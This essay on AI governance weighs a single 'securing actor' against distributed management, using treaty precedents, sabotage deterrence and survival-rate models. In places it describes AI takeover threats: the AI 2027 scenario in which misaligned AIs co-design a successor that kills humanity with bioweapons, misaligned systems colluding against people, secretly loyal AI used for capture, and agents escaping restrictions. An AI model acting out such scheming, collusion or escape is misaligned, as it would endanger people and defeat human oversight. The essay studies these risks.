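The promise was less strict than it sounds, because the treaty kept the old terms in force until new ones replaced them. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (printed by the UK Foreign Office, 1966) set 1 January 1970 only as a target for the new terms, so the United States would lose nothing if the talks ran late.

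Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of the talks, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that its first chairman, Leonard Marks, had expected to finish in one conference. Reaching agreement took 27 months, and the new terms took effect in February 1973, three years late.

The main dispute was over Comsat, the private American company that managed the system and cast the American votes. Just before the conference opened, English (1969), a Comsat lawyer, noted in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II* that the interim agreement did not say how many members had to accept its replacement. English proposed requiring acceptance by two thirds of the members, holding at least 80% of the investment. The United States held more than half of the investment, so this rule would have let it block any replacement.

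The United States nevertheless gave up a great deal. The permanent agreement capped any member's vote at 40%, which ended the American veto, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff after six more years. Washburn thought Comsat's managers accepted this because they saw that Intelsat had to change. Its membership grew from 69 to 79 during the talks, and other countries' use of the satellites was growing faster than America's, so Comsat's share was going to shrink anyway.

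Intelsat is evidence that a dominant country will sometimes keep a promise to renegotiate. But everyone involved expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it was likely to lose anyway. MacAskill and Hadshar recognize that if American dominance in AI grows instead, the United States may be less willing to give up influence. They expect an AGI project to become a world government under that same condition, so Intelsat is weakest as a precedent in the case where the plan most depends on renegotiation.

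Intelsat could also accept compromises that a securing actor could not, because a second satellite network is harmless, whereas a second project building superintelligence could defeat the purpose of the first. The Americans had wanted a single global system, but the permanent agreement let members set up regional ones. Intelsat could advise against a regional system but had no power to punish a country that went ahead. By the 1980s it had regional competitors, and in 2001 its members privatized it.

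### The UN review that never happened

The UN Charter of 1945 is a less encouraging precedent. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough study based on 20 hours of work, describes two ways to revise the Charter. An amendment needs the support of two thirds of the General Assembly and all five permanent members of the Security Council. Members can also call a general conference to review the whole Charter. One was due in 1955 but never took place.

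The UN Charter had no expiry date, so its old terms continued. It has been amended only five times, all between 1965 and 1973, to make room for a larger membership. Each permanent member can veto any proposal to remove its own veto. Britain and France therefore still have the vetoes they received in 1945, while India, then under British rule and now the most populous country, has none. Fixed votes in an AGI project could become outdated much faster, because AI might change the balance of wealth and population within a few years.

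Governments have adapted the UN without amending the Charter. They came to treat a permanent member's abstention as consent, gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and let Russia take over the Soviet seat. None of these changes reduced the number of vetoes. Informal practice also expanded the veto's use. Within a couple of years of the UN's founding, the Soviet Union was using it on matters that had little to do with war and peace, such as applications for membership. A coalition running an AGI project could likewise acquire powers that its treaty didn't grant.

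The UN would probably not exist if its veto had been easy to remove. Congress had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and made clear that the country would not join the UN without a veto. MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the votes for much the same reason. Terms that persuade a great power to join may later prevent reform.

### What happens when the time runs out

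Forethought's draft requires permanent arrangements within five years after AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. It has no provision for what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its majority by stalling. If they lapsed completely, the ban on training outside the project would end too, and half of the project's computers would still be in the United States.

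A better default might keep the ban but cut the American vote to 40% until the members agreed on something new. The United States would then lose influence by delaying. But it might refuse to sign such a treaty, or sign it and later ignore the clause.

Timing makes this harder, because the weaker members may lose their bargaining power before the coalition knows enough to write good terms. The Netherlands makes machines that advanced chip factories depend on, so it could put real pressure on the United States while the project still needed more chips. Five years after AGI, that pressure might have very little effect. The members could negotiate earlier, and another note in the series proposes a convention that would begin when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. But MacAskill and Hadshar want to postpone the permanent design because people will understand the problem better after AGI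 and will have AI to help them.

Even honest renegotiation makes the exit less secure. Suppose each time the agreement expires, there is a 5% chance that talks fail and the ban on dangerous AI lapses. If it expires every ten years, the first lapse comes after 200 years on average, less than the several hundred years Convergence Analysis asks for. The chance of no lapse in ten expiries is about 60%. Having the agreement expire less often would make lapses rarer but would leave a bad government in place for longer.

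The founders could exempt the ban from the time limit and let everything else expire. But someone would still have to enforce the ban, and that enforcer would have inspectors, powerful AI and perhaps an army when the rest of the agreement expired.

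## A world with no single securing actor

Distributed management avoids creating such an enforcer. But somebody still has to keep dangerous AI in check every year, and independent governments and companies can fail in ways that a single enforcer would not. Supporters of distributed management hope to rely on better defences, threats of sabotage, and agreements that rivals would find easier to make and keep.

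### Defences that make an attack less likely to work

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours defensive acceleration. This means developing technology that protects people, such as air filters and secure software, faster than technology that helps attackers. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss the similar idea of "sanctuary technology", which would provide safety without taking away individual freedom.

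Buterin made his case most concretely in July 2025, in a reply to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In the scenario's worse ending, misaligned American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading bioweapons in major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

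*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reprints Buterin's reply to the scenario, with comments. Buterin's main objection is that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, fast testing by a factor of 3 and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so the three measures together would reduce that to one or fewer and outbreaks would die out.

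An engineered disease could be much worse than measles, and Buterin accepts that a biological war fought with AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he doesn't require defenses to provide complete protection. An AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of failing even partly.

This approach relies on a great many people, including builders, health officials and programmers, to keep their defences up to date indefinitely. Most of their failures would stay local. If one country neglected testing, the other two measures would cut transmission only sixfold, and each measles case there would still infect two or three people, but its neighbours could stop the disease within their own borders.

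A failure by whoever builds the best AI would be harder to contain, because the defenders would need AI almost as good as the attacker's. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to absorb their competitors or drive them out of business. If the only advanced AI systems left were misaligned, they could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that might stop them. He thinks a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead. But at least one of them would also have to solve alignment, which he expects to take more than three months.

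Tom Davidson replied that a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month gap might not matter much. His argument is good for factories and robot armies but weaker for hacking. Lukas Finnveden raised the further problem that several misaligned systems might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson thought one might instead inform on the others for a reward, since people can use courts and contracts to make their promises believable. Finnveden doubted that people would offer a large enough reward.

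Buterin himself says that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. His plan therefore also needs a way to keep the leaders close together, which defences such as better air filters won't provide.

### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

Rival governments might use force to stop any one AI project from pulling far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. The sabotage starts with covert interference in training and can go as far as missile strikes on data centres. States have reason to do this whether or not they expect the rival to keep control of its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it could let the rival dominate the others.

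The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the principle that no nuclear power will attack another because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make that position more stable, they recommend that governments agree in advance on which responses are more serious, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. Terrorists would be harder to deter, so governments would also track advanced chips and guard model weights.

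Sabotage is more practical now than it was in 1948, when American planners struggled to find Soviet atomic sites, because a large data centre is much easier to find. But the threat also has to be believable. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that every major power would need to take superintelligence seriously, expect a rival to attack, and expect the attack either to work or to lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Mowshowitz worries most about a real threat that the other side does not believe, because the project would go ahead and trigger the attack.

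Intelligence agencies would have to keep watching for as long as the danger lasted. Adding more watchers makes a secret bid for power less likely to succeed, because one might notice what another missed, but it also makes an unnecessary war more likely. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 70% chance of detecting and stopping a dangerous project. The chance that all three fail is only 2.7%. But if each also has a 2% chance a year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is about 45%.

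Sabotage may also become less useful. Mowshowitz doubts that a delay of a few months would achieve much and expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems take over the work and check it for errors. Developers could give up some efficiency to spread training across smaller, less visible sites.

Deterrence of this kind would also apply to a well-meaning securing actor. Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American project to build superintelligence in a desert compound partly because China would see it by satellite and would not wait to find out whether it worked. Anyone planning a centralized exit has to include that reaction in the entry risk.

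### Agreements that are easier to make and keep

On a more cooperative path, governments, companies and eventually AI systems would form coalitions whose members all gained from belonging. The aim would be to avoid both domination by one actor and unrestrained competition among many. Members would use AI to find possible deals, negotiate them and check compliance, then spend part of the gains on shared defences. Better defences would make membership more attractive, so the coalitions would grow. This path depends on AI improving gradually enough for institutions to keep up, and on nobody gaining a decisive lead in the meantime.

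Small groups have managed something similar without a government over them. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots in the 1970s, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. States also cooperated to phase out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

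Agreements between great powers are harder, even when both sides would gain. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by dividing the disputed resources accordingly, but the first country might then use the strength it gained to demand more. A state may also be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing secrets. Cryptography might let it prove one fact while hiding the rest, and rivals could put money in escrow that they would lose if they cheated. They might also build a "treaty bot" together, a machine that enforces the agreement without taking orders from either side.

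Each side would then have to trust a machine that its rival had helped to design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for checking nuclear warheads that appeared fair but secretly favoured one side. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling a weapon while keeping it. Stricter programming languages might have prevented that trick, though Assadi notes that they would not rule out every deception.

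The members of such a coalition have to keep checking one another and paying for the common defences. If one of them cheats, the others can exclude it or withhold its deposit, which is probably enough when cheating does slow damage. For example, illegal CFC production, much of it in eastern China, went on for several years in the 2010s before scientists traced it, but the ozone layer survived. If a member secretly built superintelligence, however, the others might find out too late for the loss of its deposit to matter to it.

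### Whether a shared process is safer

Despite these weaknesses, a group of institutions might be safer than one that plans to save the world alone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch considers a laboratory that intends to use its AI to burn the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Other laboratories would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and would rush to carry out their own plans first. The laboratory would also need staff who were willing to violate other companies' property rights and other countries' borders. Its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them would leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

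Critch would prefer several states and companies to make the same change in stages. His example is a worldwide network that would physically shut down computers running rogue AI. One group might design the equipment and others might install it in their own countries, so no institution would threaten to impose the whole scheme.

The history of the atomic bomb supports his account of fear. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945 without waiting for an American ultimatum, which suggests that a lead can frighten rivals whatever its owner intends. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton wanted the chance of igniting the atmosphere to be below about three in a million.

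Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk writer whose example of burning GPUs Critch was criticizing, replied that the shared version sounded gentler only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer, operate the shutdown devices and deal with countries that refused. This is a strong objection to the shared version, because a network able to do all that would have much of the power of a securing actor, even if many institutions had built it.

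Another commenter, Rob B, distinguished two meanings of "safer". A process can be less likely to cause a disaster itself, or less likely to be followed by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests to reduce the harm that faulty ones might do, but the shortage of tests did far more harm. Suppose a unilateral plan has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe and, if it does not, a 10% chance of coming too late to prevent one. Suppose a shared process has only a 2% chance of causing catastrophe but otherwise a 30% chance of coming too late. The shared process is safer in the first sense, but its total risk is about 31%, compared with about 24% for the unilateral plan.

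With more time, the comparison would reverse. If both plans had a 10% chance of coming too late, the total risk of the shared process would be only 12%. Critch has therefore given a good reason to expect a shared process to do less harm, but whether it would depends on how soon somebody else would build dangerous AI. People disagreed widely about that. Rob B gave shared processes about a 2% to 5% chance of saving the future, and a commenter who expected smoother progress gave planned pivotal acts roughly the same chance.

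### War, proliferation and competitive erosion

A world that relied on these methods could still fail abruptly. A state might mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance and start a war by attacking it. Dangerous capabilities might spread to groups that nobody can deter or bargain with. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to let groups with as little expertise carry out far worse attacks.

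They disagree with Buterin about how to prevent this. He wants capable AI to spread widely enough that nobody falls far behind, and he thinks hostility to open models adds to the danger. They think attackers have the advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure, where old software may go unpatched for years, so they want to restrict access. Both concerns are reasonable, but the same open model could help a small country defend itself and help a cult make a weapon. Under distributed management, people would have to keep deciding which danger was greater for each capability.

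A world with no single securing actor could also fail without an attack or a mistake. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, though no individual or government had chosen this for humanity.

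AI could produce similar pressure much faster. A company that kept human managers might lose to one that let AI make the decisions, and the same might be true of armies. Digital minds could copy themselves and compete for work, and the most successful copies might be those that cared only about work. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious because consciousness did not help them compete. All this could happen even if every government stayed independent and every defence worked.

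Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defence could each prevent an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least the chance that they are all missing. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of no strong advantage for defence if both are missing. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 18%, leaving aside the possibility that humanity dies out first. He doesn't endorse any particular figures, and he leaves open how good or bad such a future would be.

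Buterin's defences and the cooperative path could each supply one of these conditions. Deterrence by sabotage would supply none of them, because it might prevent any one state from winning the competition but would not end it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI in their economies and armies partly to compete.

### Drifting into a permanent order

Distributed management can also end in a singleton that nobody planned. Deterrence by sabotage works only while rivals can damage one another's projects. A state that learned to protect its own data centres while disabling everyone else's would become a securing actor, perhaps believing it was only defending itself. Buterin warns that governments might all depend on one company for their physical security, which would give that company control over all their defences. A coalition that everyone had to join, and that could use force against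 members who disobeyed, would be a world government even if it wasn't called one. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 begins as a way to enforce a treaty between two rivals.

Assadi adds some routes that have little to do with safety policy. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. If AI did the same for a country that already had 15%, that country could end up with nearly all world output. A new ideology might also unite the world. In 600 AD, someone predicting who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed Islam, which did not yet exist.

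Even a small yearly chance of entering a permanent order adds up. If the chance is a constant 0.3% a year, it comes to 26% over a century and 95% over a thousand years. A distributed world with a steady chance of centralizing therefore eventually does so, by the same arithmetic that critics use against distributed management, and some of the orders it might enter would be tyrannies. The long-run risk of distributed management has to include this risk of bad centralization, which its defenders often count only against centralized management.

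The same reasoning also helps them somewhat, because it means distributed management need not end in disaster. If the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes is 0.2%, the permanent order comes first 60% of the time. If half of such orders are good, the world has a 30% chance of ending up in a good one, a 30% chance of a bad one and a 40% chance of the other catastrophe. As a distributed world becomes safer in other respects, its future depends more on how it eventually centralizes. If better defences cut the other risk to 0.02% a year, some permanent order comes first 94% of the time, and most of the remaining danger is that it will be a bad one.

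An order that arose by accident might well be worse than a planned one. Nobody would have agreed on voting rules or given outsiders a way to shut it down, and a conqueror might see no reason to add these later. But the wrong people can take over a plan too, so the difference may be smaller than planners hope.

The yearly chance of the world uniting might also fall. No state has ever ruled the whole world, although for most of history none had the technology to do it. If rivals became steadily harder to conquer and better at cooperating, a divided world might never unite. If it did unite, an order that looked permanent might decay and the world might divide again. Hanson would expect this of a world government built on existing forms of government.

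Strong defence is the most obvious way to stop the drift, but MacAskill points out that if nobody can conquer anybody else, whoever holds territory when defence becomes dominant may keep it indefinitely. Assadi mentions the Andaman islanders, whose remoteness protected their way of life from farming societies for thousands of years. Strong defence would equally protect a state that enslaved its people or its digital minds. Even without a global tyrant, the world could have several permanent local tyrannies that their free neighbours would be unable to remove.

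## Comparing the long-run risk of the two arrangements

Either arrangement could end in extinction or in a tyranny that nobody can remove, so the choice between them depends on how likely each is to end that way, and how soon. The cases differ widely in how fast things went wrong, or would go wrong, and in whether anyone outside could correct the problem.

| Case | Main failure | Speed | Could outsiders correct it? | Is it reversible? |
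|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic monopoly | A rival refuses control and catches up | Four years | Outsiders caused it | The monopoly never came back, but no catastrophe followed |
| Soviet Union and Maoist China | Successors stop believing in the founders' aims | Decades | Yes, mostly by example | Yes |
| Premodern states | Decay, conquest or a coup | About 200 years on average | Yes, often by conquest | Usually, because new states replaced them |
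| OpenAI and Anthropic | Weakened promises, and AI agents that escape restrictions | Years for the promises, weeks for the agents | Yes, through officials, investigators and victims | So far |
| One national AI project | Leaders capture it, perhaps with secretly loyal AI | Perhaps very fast | Only while they still have some power over it | Probably not |
| Coalition project | Temporary terms become permanent, or a member seizes the computers | Years | Other members could, while the project still needs them | Doubtful |
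| AI-run institution | A shared flaw, or faithful service to bad goals | At the founding, or after a very long time | No | Probably not |
| Distributed world | War, a secret AI project, or slow erosion by competition | Hours to centuries | Often, if the damage is local | Only if humanity survives and stays free |

Most past orders that failed did so in ways that other people could repair. Nearly all the possible irreparable failures involve AI that nobody has built yet, so the case for expecting them rests on argument. History therefore gives a rough idea of how often a central order would decay, but almost no idea of how often someone would capture one permanently. A model of the choice between the two arrangements should treat those two rates separately.

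### When a lasting order overtakes a divided world

All the numbers in this model are illustrative. Let h be the yearly chance of existential catastrophe under distributed management, including drift into a bad permanent order. Let g be the corresponding chance under central control, including permanent capture, bad lock-in, and any AI disaster that the securing actor fails to prevent. Let p be the entry risk. The chance of surviving T years, meaning avoiding both extinction and permanent tyranny, is e^(−hT) under distributed management and (1 − p) × e^(−gT) under a centralized exit that lasts.

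Suppose that h is 0.2% a year, g is 0.05% a year and p is 20%. The value of p is a guess. For h, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. That is about 0.18% a year if spread over a century, although it covers every existential risk and not just AI. For g, Caplan's 25% chance of a lasting world tyranny once there is only one country comes to about 0.03% a year over his thousand years, which leaves about 0.02% a year for everything else.

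The exit starts 20 percentage points behind and loses ground more slowly afterwards. Setting the two chances equal and taking logarithms gives the time at which it catches up:

T = −ln(1 − p) / (h − g)

With these numbers, T is about 149 years. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the first 50 years under distributed management and a 78% chance under the exit. For the first 1,000 years, the chances would be 14% and 49%. Two people who accept all these numbers could still disagree about the exit if one cares mostly about the next century and the other about the next thousand years.

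The crossing time is sensitive to the inputs. It falls to 34 years if the entry risk is 5% and rises to 462 years if the entry risk is 50%. If g is 0.19%, just below h, the exit takes over 2,200 years to catch up. If g is at least as high as h, the exit never catches up, however small the entry risk. Critics of centralized control therefore only have to show that living under it is about as dangerous as living without it, not that it is sure to fail.

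### If the order decays

That calculation assumes that the order lasts until a catastrophe ends it. Suppose instead that it decays at a constant rate d, and the world then goes back to distributed management with its old hazard rate h. Humanity can reach year T in two ways. The order may still be standing, which requires T years with neither catastrophe nor decay and has a probability of e^(−(g+d)T). Or the order may have decayed in some earlier year t, with a probability density of d × e^(−(g+d)t), and humanity may have survived the remaining years at the old rate, with a probability of e^(−h(T−t)). Adding up the second possibility over every t, adding the first, and multiplying by the chance of a successful entry gives

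S(T) = (1 − p) × [d × e^(−hT) − (h − g) × e^(−(g+d)T)] / (g + d − h)

If g + d is greater than h, the second term in the brackets shrinks faster than the first. In the long run, S(T) is therefore a fixed multiple of e^(−hT), the chance of surviving under distributed management. The multiple is (1 − p) × d / (g + d − h), which is greater than 1 whenever

p < (h − g) / d

If d is the yearly chance that the order ends, the order lasts 1/d years on average. The highest entry risk worth accepting is the amount by which the order reduces yearly risk, multiplied by its average life in years. If d is 0.5%, the average life is 200 years, so reducing the yearly risk by 0.15 percentage points justifies an entry risk of up to 30%.

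At an entry risk of 20%, the decaying order catches up with distributed management after about 250 years, compared with 149 years for an order that lasts. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 15% with the decaying order and 14% under distributed management. That is a small gain for such a large initial risk. Still, an order that is certain to collapse can be worth having for the delay it provides, so the fact that empires always fall does not refute the case for one.

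The value of d has some historical support. The ancient empires that Arbesman (2011) studied lasted about 220 years on average, and their risk of ending did not seem to change with age. Using that average would raise the break-even entry risk to 33%. The gamma and log-normal distributions fitted his data better than the exponential distribution that a constant rate of decay would produce, but he preferred the exponential because it needs only one parameter.

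If Scheffer and colleagues are right that the risk rises with a state's age, the order's lifespan would be more predictable than the model assumes. This would make little difference to the break-even entry risk, which would be 26% for an order that lasted exactly 200 years and between 26% and 30% for one that had the same average life but whose risk of decay rose with age. A much bigger uncertainty is whether the end of a premodern state resembles the end of a securing actor.

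The rule stops applying if the order is durable enough. When g + d is less than h, which here means the order lasts more than 667 years on average, the exit's advantage keeps growing, and any entry risk below 100% is eventually worth taking. That may take a very long time, though, and few people would accept a 90% chance of disaster now for better odds in the distant future.

### Endings that leave the world worse off

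The model has so far assumed that a decayed order leaves the world where it found it. But the order might end when a faction captures it for good, or its collapse might start a war that nobody survives. Let q be the proportion of endings, previously counted as harmless decay, that turn out to be irreversible disasters. The break-even entry risk then becomes

1 − [1 − (h − g) / d] / (1 − q)

If one ending in ten is irreversible, the break-even entry risk drops from 30% to 22%. If two in ten are, it drops to 12.5%, and a 20% entry risk is no longer worth taking. At three in ten it reaches zero, so the exit would not be worth taking even if entry were safe.

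The most serious part of the reply to critics of distributed management is that the same institution can decay harmlessly if its officials drift away or become a permanent tyranny if one of them takes over. AI police and soldiers would probably make such takeovers more common than they have been in the past.

The order could also end without causing harm itself but leave a more dangerous world. If the securing actor had banned advanced AI for two centuries while computers kept improving, dangerous systems might be much cheaper to build once the ban lapsed. Governments and companies would also have had no practice at managing the risk themselves. If the hazard rate after the collapse were 0.3% and there were no entry risk, the exit would be ahead for about 560 years and behind from then on. With a 20% entry risk, it would never be ahead.

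The order might also leave the world safer, if researchers used the time to learn how to build AI that does what its makers intend. If the hazard rate after the collapse is 0.1%, the exit gives a much higher chance of survival over 1,000 years, and its lead keeps growing. The table gives the chance of survival in each case, assuming an entry risk of 20% and an average life of 200 years for the orders that decay.

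| Arrangement | 50 years | 100 years | 250 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed management | 90% | 82% | 61% | 14% |
| Exit that lasts | 78% | 76% | 71% | 49% |
| Exit that decays, hazard returns to 0.2% | 77% | 74% | 61% | 15% |
| Exit that decays, hazard rises to 0.3% | 77% | 72% | 55% | 8% |
| Exit that decays, hazard falls to 0.1% | 78% | 75% | 67% | 33% |

Over the first century, the chance of survival is almost the same under all three decaying orders. Over a thousand years, it ranges from 8% to 33%, depending on what the order leaves behind when it collapses. Even the highest of these figures is well below the 49% chance under an order that lasts.

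### Uncertain hazard rates

Nobody knows h to within a factor of ten, and putting an average guess into the formula gives badly wrong answers. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% a year. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years at the lower rate and almost none at the higher, so its overall chance would be the average of the two, about 45%. Using the average rate of about 0.5% would instead give a 0.6% chance.

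Economists faced the same problem when deciding how much benefits in the distant future are worth today. A discount rate shrinks the value of future benefits just as a hazard rate shrinks the chance of surviving to enjoy them. Newell and Pizer (2003) consider $1,000 received in 200 years when the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% makes it worth 34 cents today, but averaging its value at each rate makes it worth $68. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the general result that one should average the discount factors rather than the rates. As the horizon recedes, the effective rate then falls towards the lowest rate that has any chance of being right.

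This happens because a long run of safe years is evidence that the hazard rate was low all along. In the example, people who had survived 500 years would be over 99% sure that they lived in the safer world. Their estimate of the yearly risk would have fallen from about 0.5% to about 0.02%, even though the actual risk had not changed.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* uses this point against the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change that assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. At that rate, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is less than one in 22,000. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. For someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%. Replacing 0.1% with 1% would still give about 18%, because the higher rate contributes almost nothing over that period.

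Uncertainty about h alone makes distributed management look better in the very long run. Suppose the lasting exit has a 20% entry risk and a known g of 0.05%, while the distributed world's hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The exit gives a higher chance of survival from about year 58 until about year 1,175. After that its chance is permanently lower, even though its yearly risk is only a tenth of the average of the two possible distributed rates. After 10,000 years, the chance of survival is about 0.5% with the exit and 18% with distributed management.

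But g is uncertain too. If it also averages 0.05% but is equally likely to be 0.001% or 0.099%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years under the exit is 36%, which puts the exit ahead again. The order's rate of decay is also uncertain, and even a modest chance that the order would last indefinitely strongly affects the results for the distant future. Over the very long run, each arrangement's chance of being extremely safe matters far more than its average danger.

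### Whether the danger will pass

Philosophers have debated that chance as the time-of-perils hypothesis. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization passes through a "time of perils" after it invents technology powerful enough to destroy it. The hypothesis is that existential risk is unusually high now and will remain so for a few centuries, then drop permanently to a very low level if humanity survives.

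Toby Ord thinks lasting safety is achievable if people keep reducing the risk. In passages quoted in *What is existential security?*, he calculates that if the risk started at 1% a century and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He describes this as keeping to a risk budget for the entire future. Continuing to reduce the risk may be easier than it sounds, because work done now, such as building institutions that study the risks, also helps later centuries. Humanity might also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

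His starting point is much safer than the one assumed here. If h starts at 0.2% a year and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving forever is only 15%. An exit with a 20% entry risk, followed by an annual risk that starts at 0.05% and falls equally fast, has a 50% chance. Distributed management could match that if its risk fell by a quarter each century. The exit's lower starting risk can therefore make a large difference, but it may not be enough if a single authority learns more slowly than a world of competing ones, as Hanson's worries about rot suggest it might.

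The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he points out that people who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. He finds the usual reasons for optimism weak. Those who hope humanity will grow wiser give few details. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, although the worst risks come from technology, and assumes that societies spend money on safety in the best possible way.

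These are good objections to the idea that h will fall by itself. They are much weaker against a centralized exit, because Thorstad explicitly sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilization under a single entity. He does doubt that institutions founded today will last for millions of years, but Finnveden and his co-authors give reasons to think that AI could change this, and Thorstad's paper doesn't address them.

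He also considers political unity. A government cares mainly about its own people, and several countries contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting the world would therefore multiply the number of people a government cares about by at most twenty. He thinks this is far too little, because the economics of the far future requires reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. Over shorter periods, though, a factor of twenty would be plenty. If it cut the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.01%, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years.

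Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, reply that he has misunderstood how unity helps. They argue that it would mainly stop great powers from fighting and racing each other to build dangerous technology, whatever their governments care about. Their argument is the stronger one for AI, because a government that cares deeply about survival may still cut corners if it expects a rival to build superintelligence first.

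It is less clear that their argument favours a centralized exit. Their "world system of governance" could be a world state with a monopoly on force or a close union of independent countries, something like the European Union. A proposal by the political theorist Daniel Deudney falls in between, and would require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use the most dangerous weapons. Jebari and Adler regard these as quite similar ways of reducing extinction risk. Here, however, the world state and the union are on opposite sides of the comparison, since the world state would be a centralized exit and the union would be distributed management with a falling h. By considering only extinction, Jebari and Adler also leave out tyranny, the danger that most distinguishes the two, so a world state that enslaved everybody would count as a success.

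Jebari and Adler rely heavily on other theorists for the claim that such a system would last. Alexander Wendt, a scholar of international relations, believes that a world state is inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years. In his view, people who are denied recognition as equals will keep fighting for it and are hard to hold down, so only a state that recognizes everyone can be stable. A loyal army of AI systems would make holding them down easier. Francis Fukuyama expects liberal democracy to last because it satisfies human needs better than its rivals, but that also assumes that people whose needs go unmet can do something about it. Jebari and Adler themselves claim only that humanity is likely to survive for centuries, and perhaps millennia, after the time of perils.

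Wendt guesses that a world state will arrive in 200 years. At a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, humanity has a 67% chance of surviving until then. A deliberate exit now, with an entry risk of 20%, would be less risky if it led to an equally good order, but a rushed exit probably wouldn't.

### One dangerous passage or a permanent threat

*Extinction risk and longtermism* raises a more basic problem with using a constant h for AI. It distinguishes state risks, such as nuclear war, which last as long as people live with their cause, from transition risks, which arise during a change and end when it is complete. The arrival of superintelligence may be a transition risk, in that it might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, the danger may not persist. The essay adds that some suspected dangers may not exist at all. Superintelligence could turn out to be impossible, for example, and whether it is possible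 doesn't change from year to year.

If AI is purely a transition risk, the case for a centralized exit is much weaker. Suppose that under distributed management, the arrival of superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe and is harmless afterwards. An exit with a 20% entry risk would offer the same chance of survival at first, but that chance would then fall because the securing actor could still be captured, even though the danger it guarded against had passed. After 1,000 years, the chance of survival would be 80% without the exit and 49% with it.

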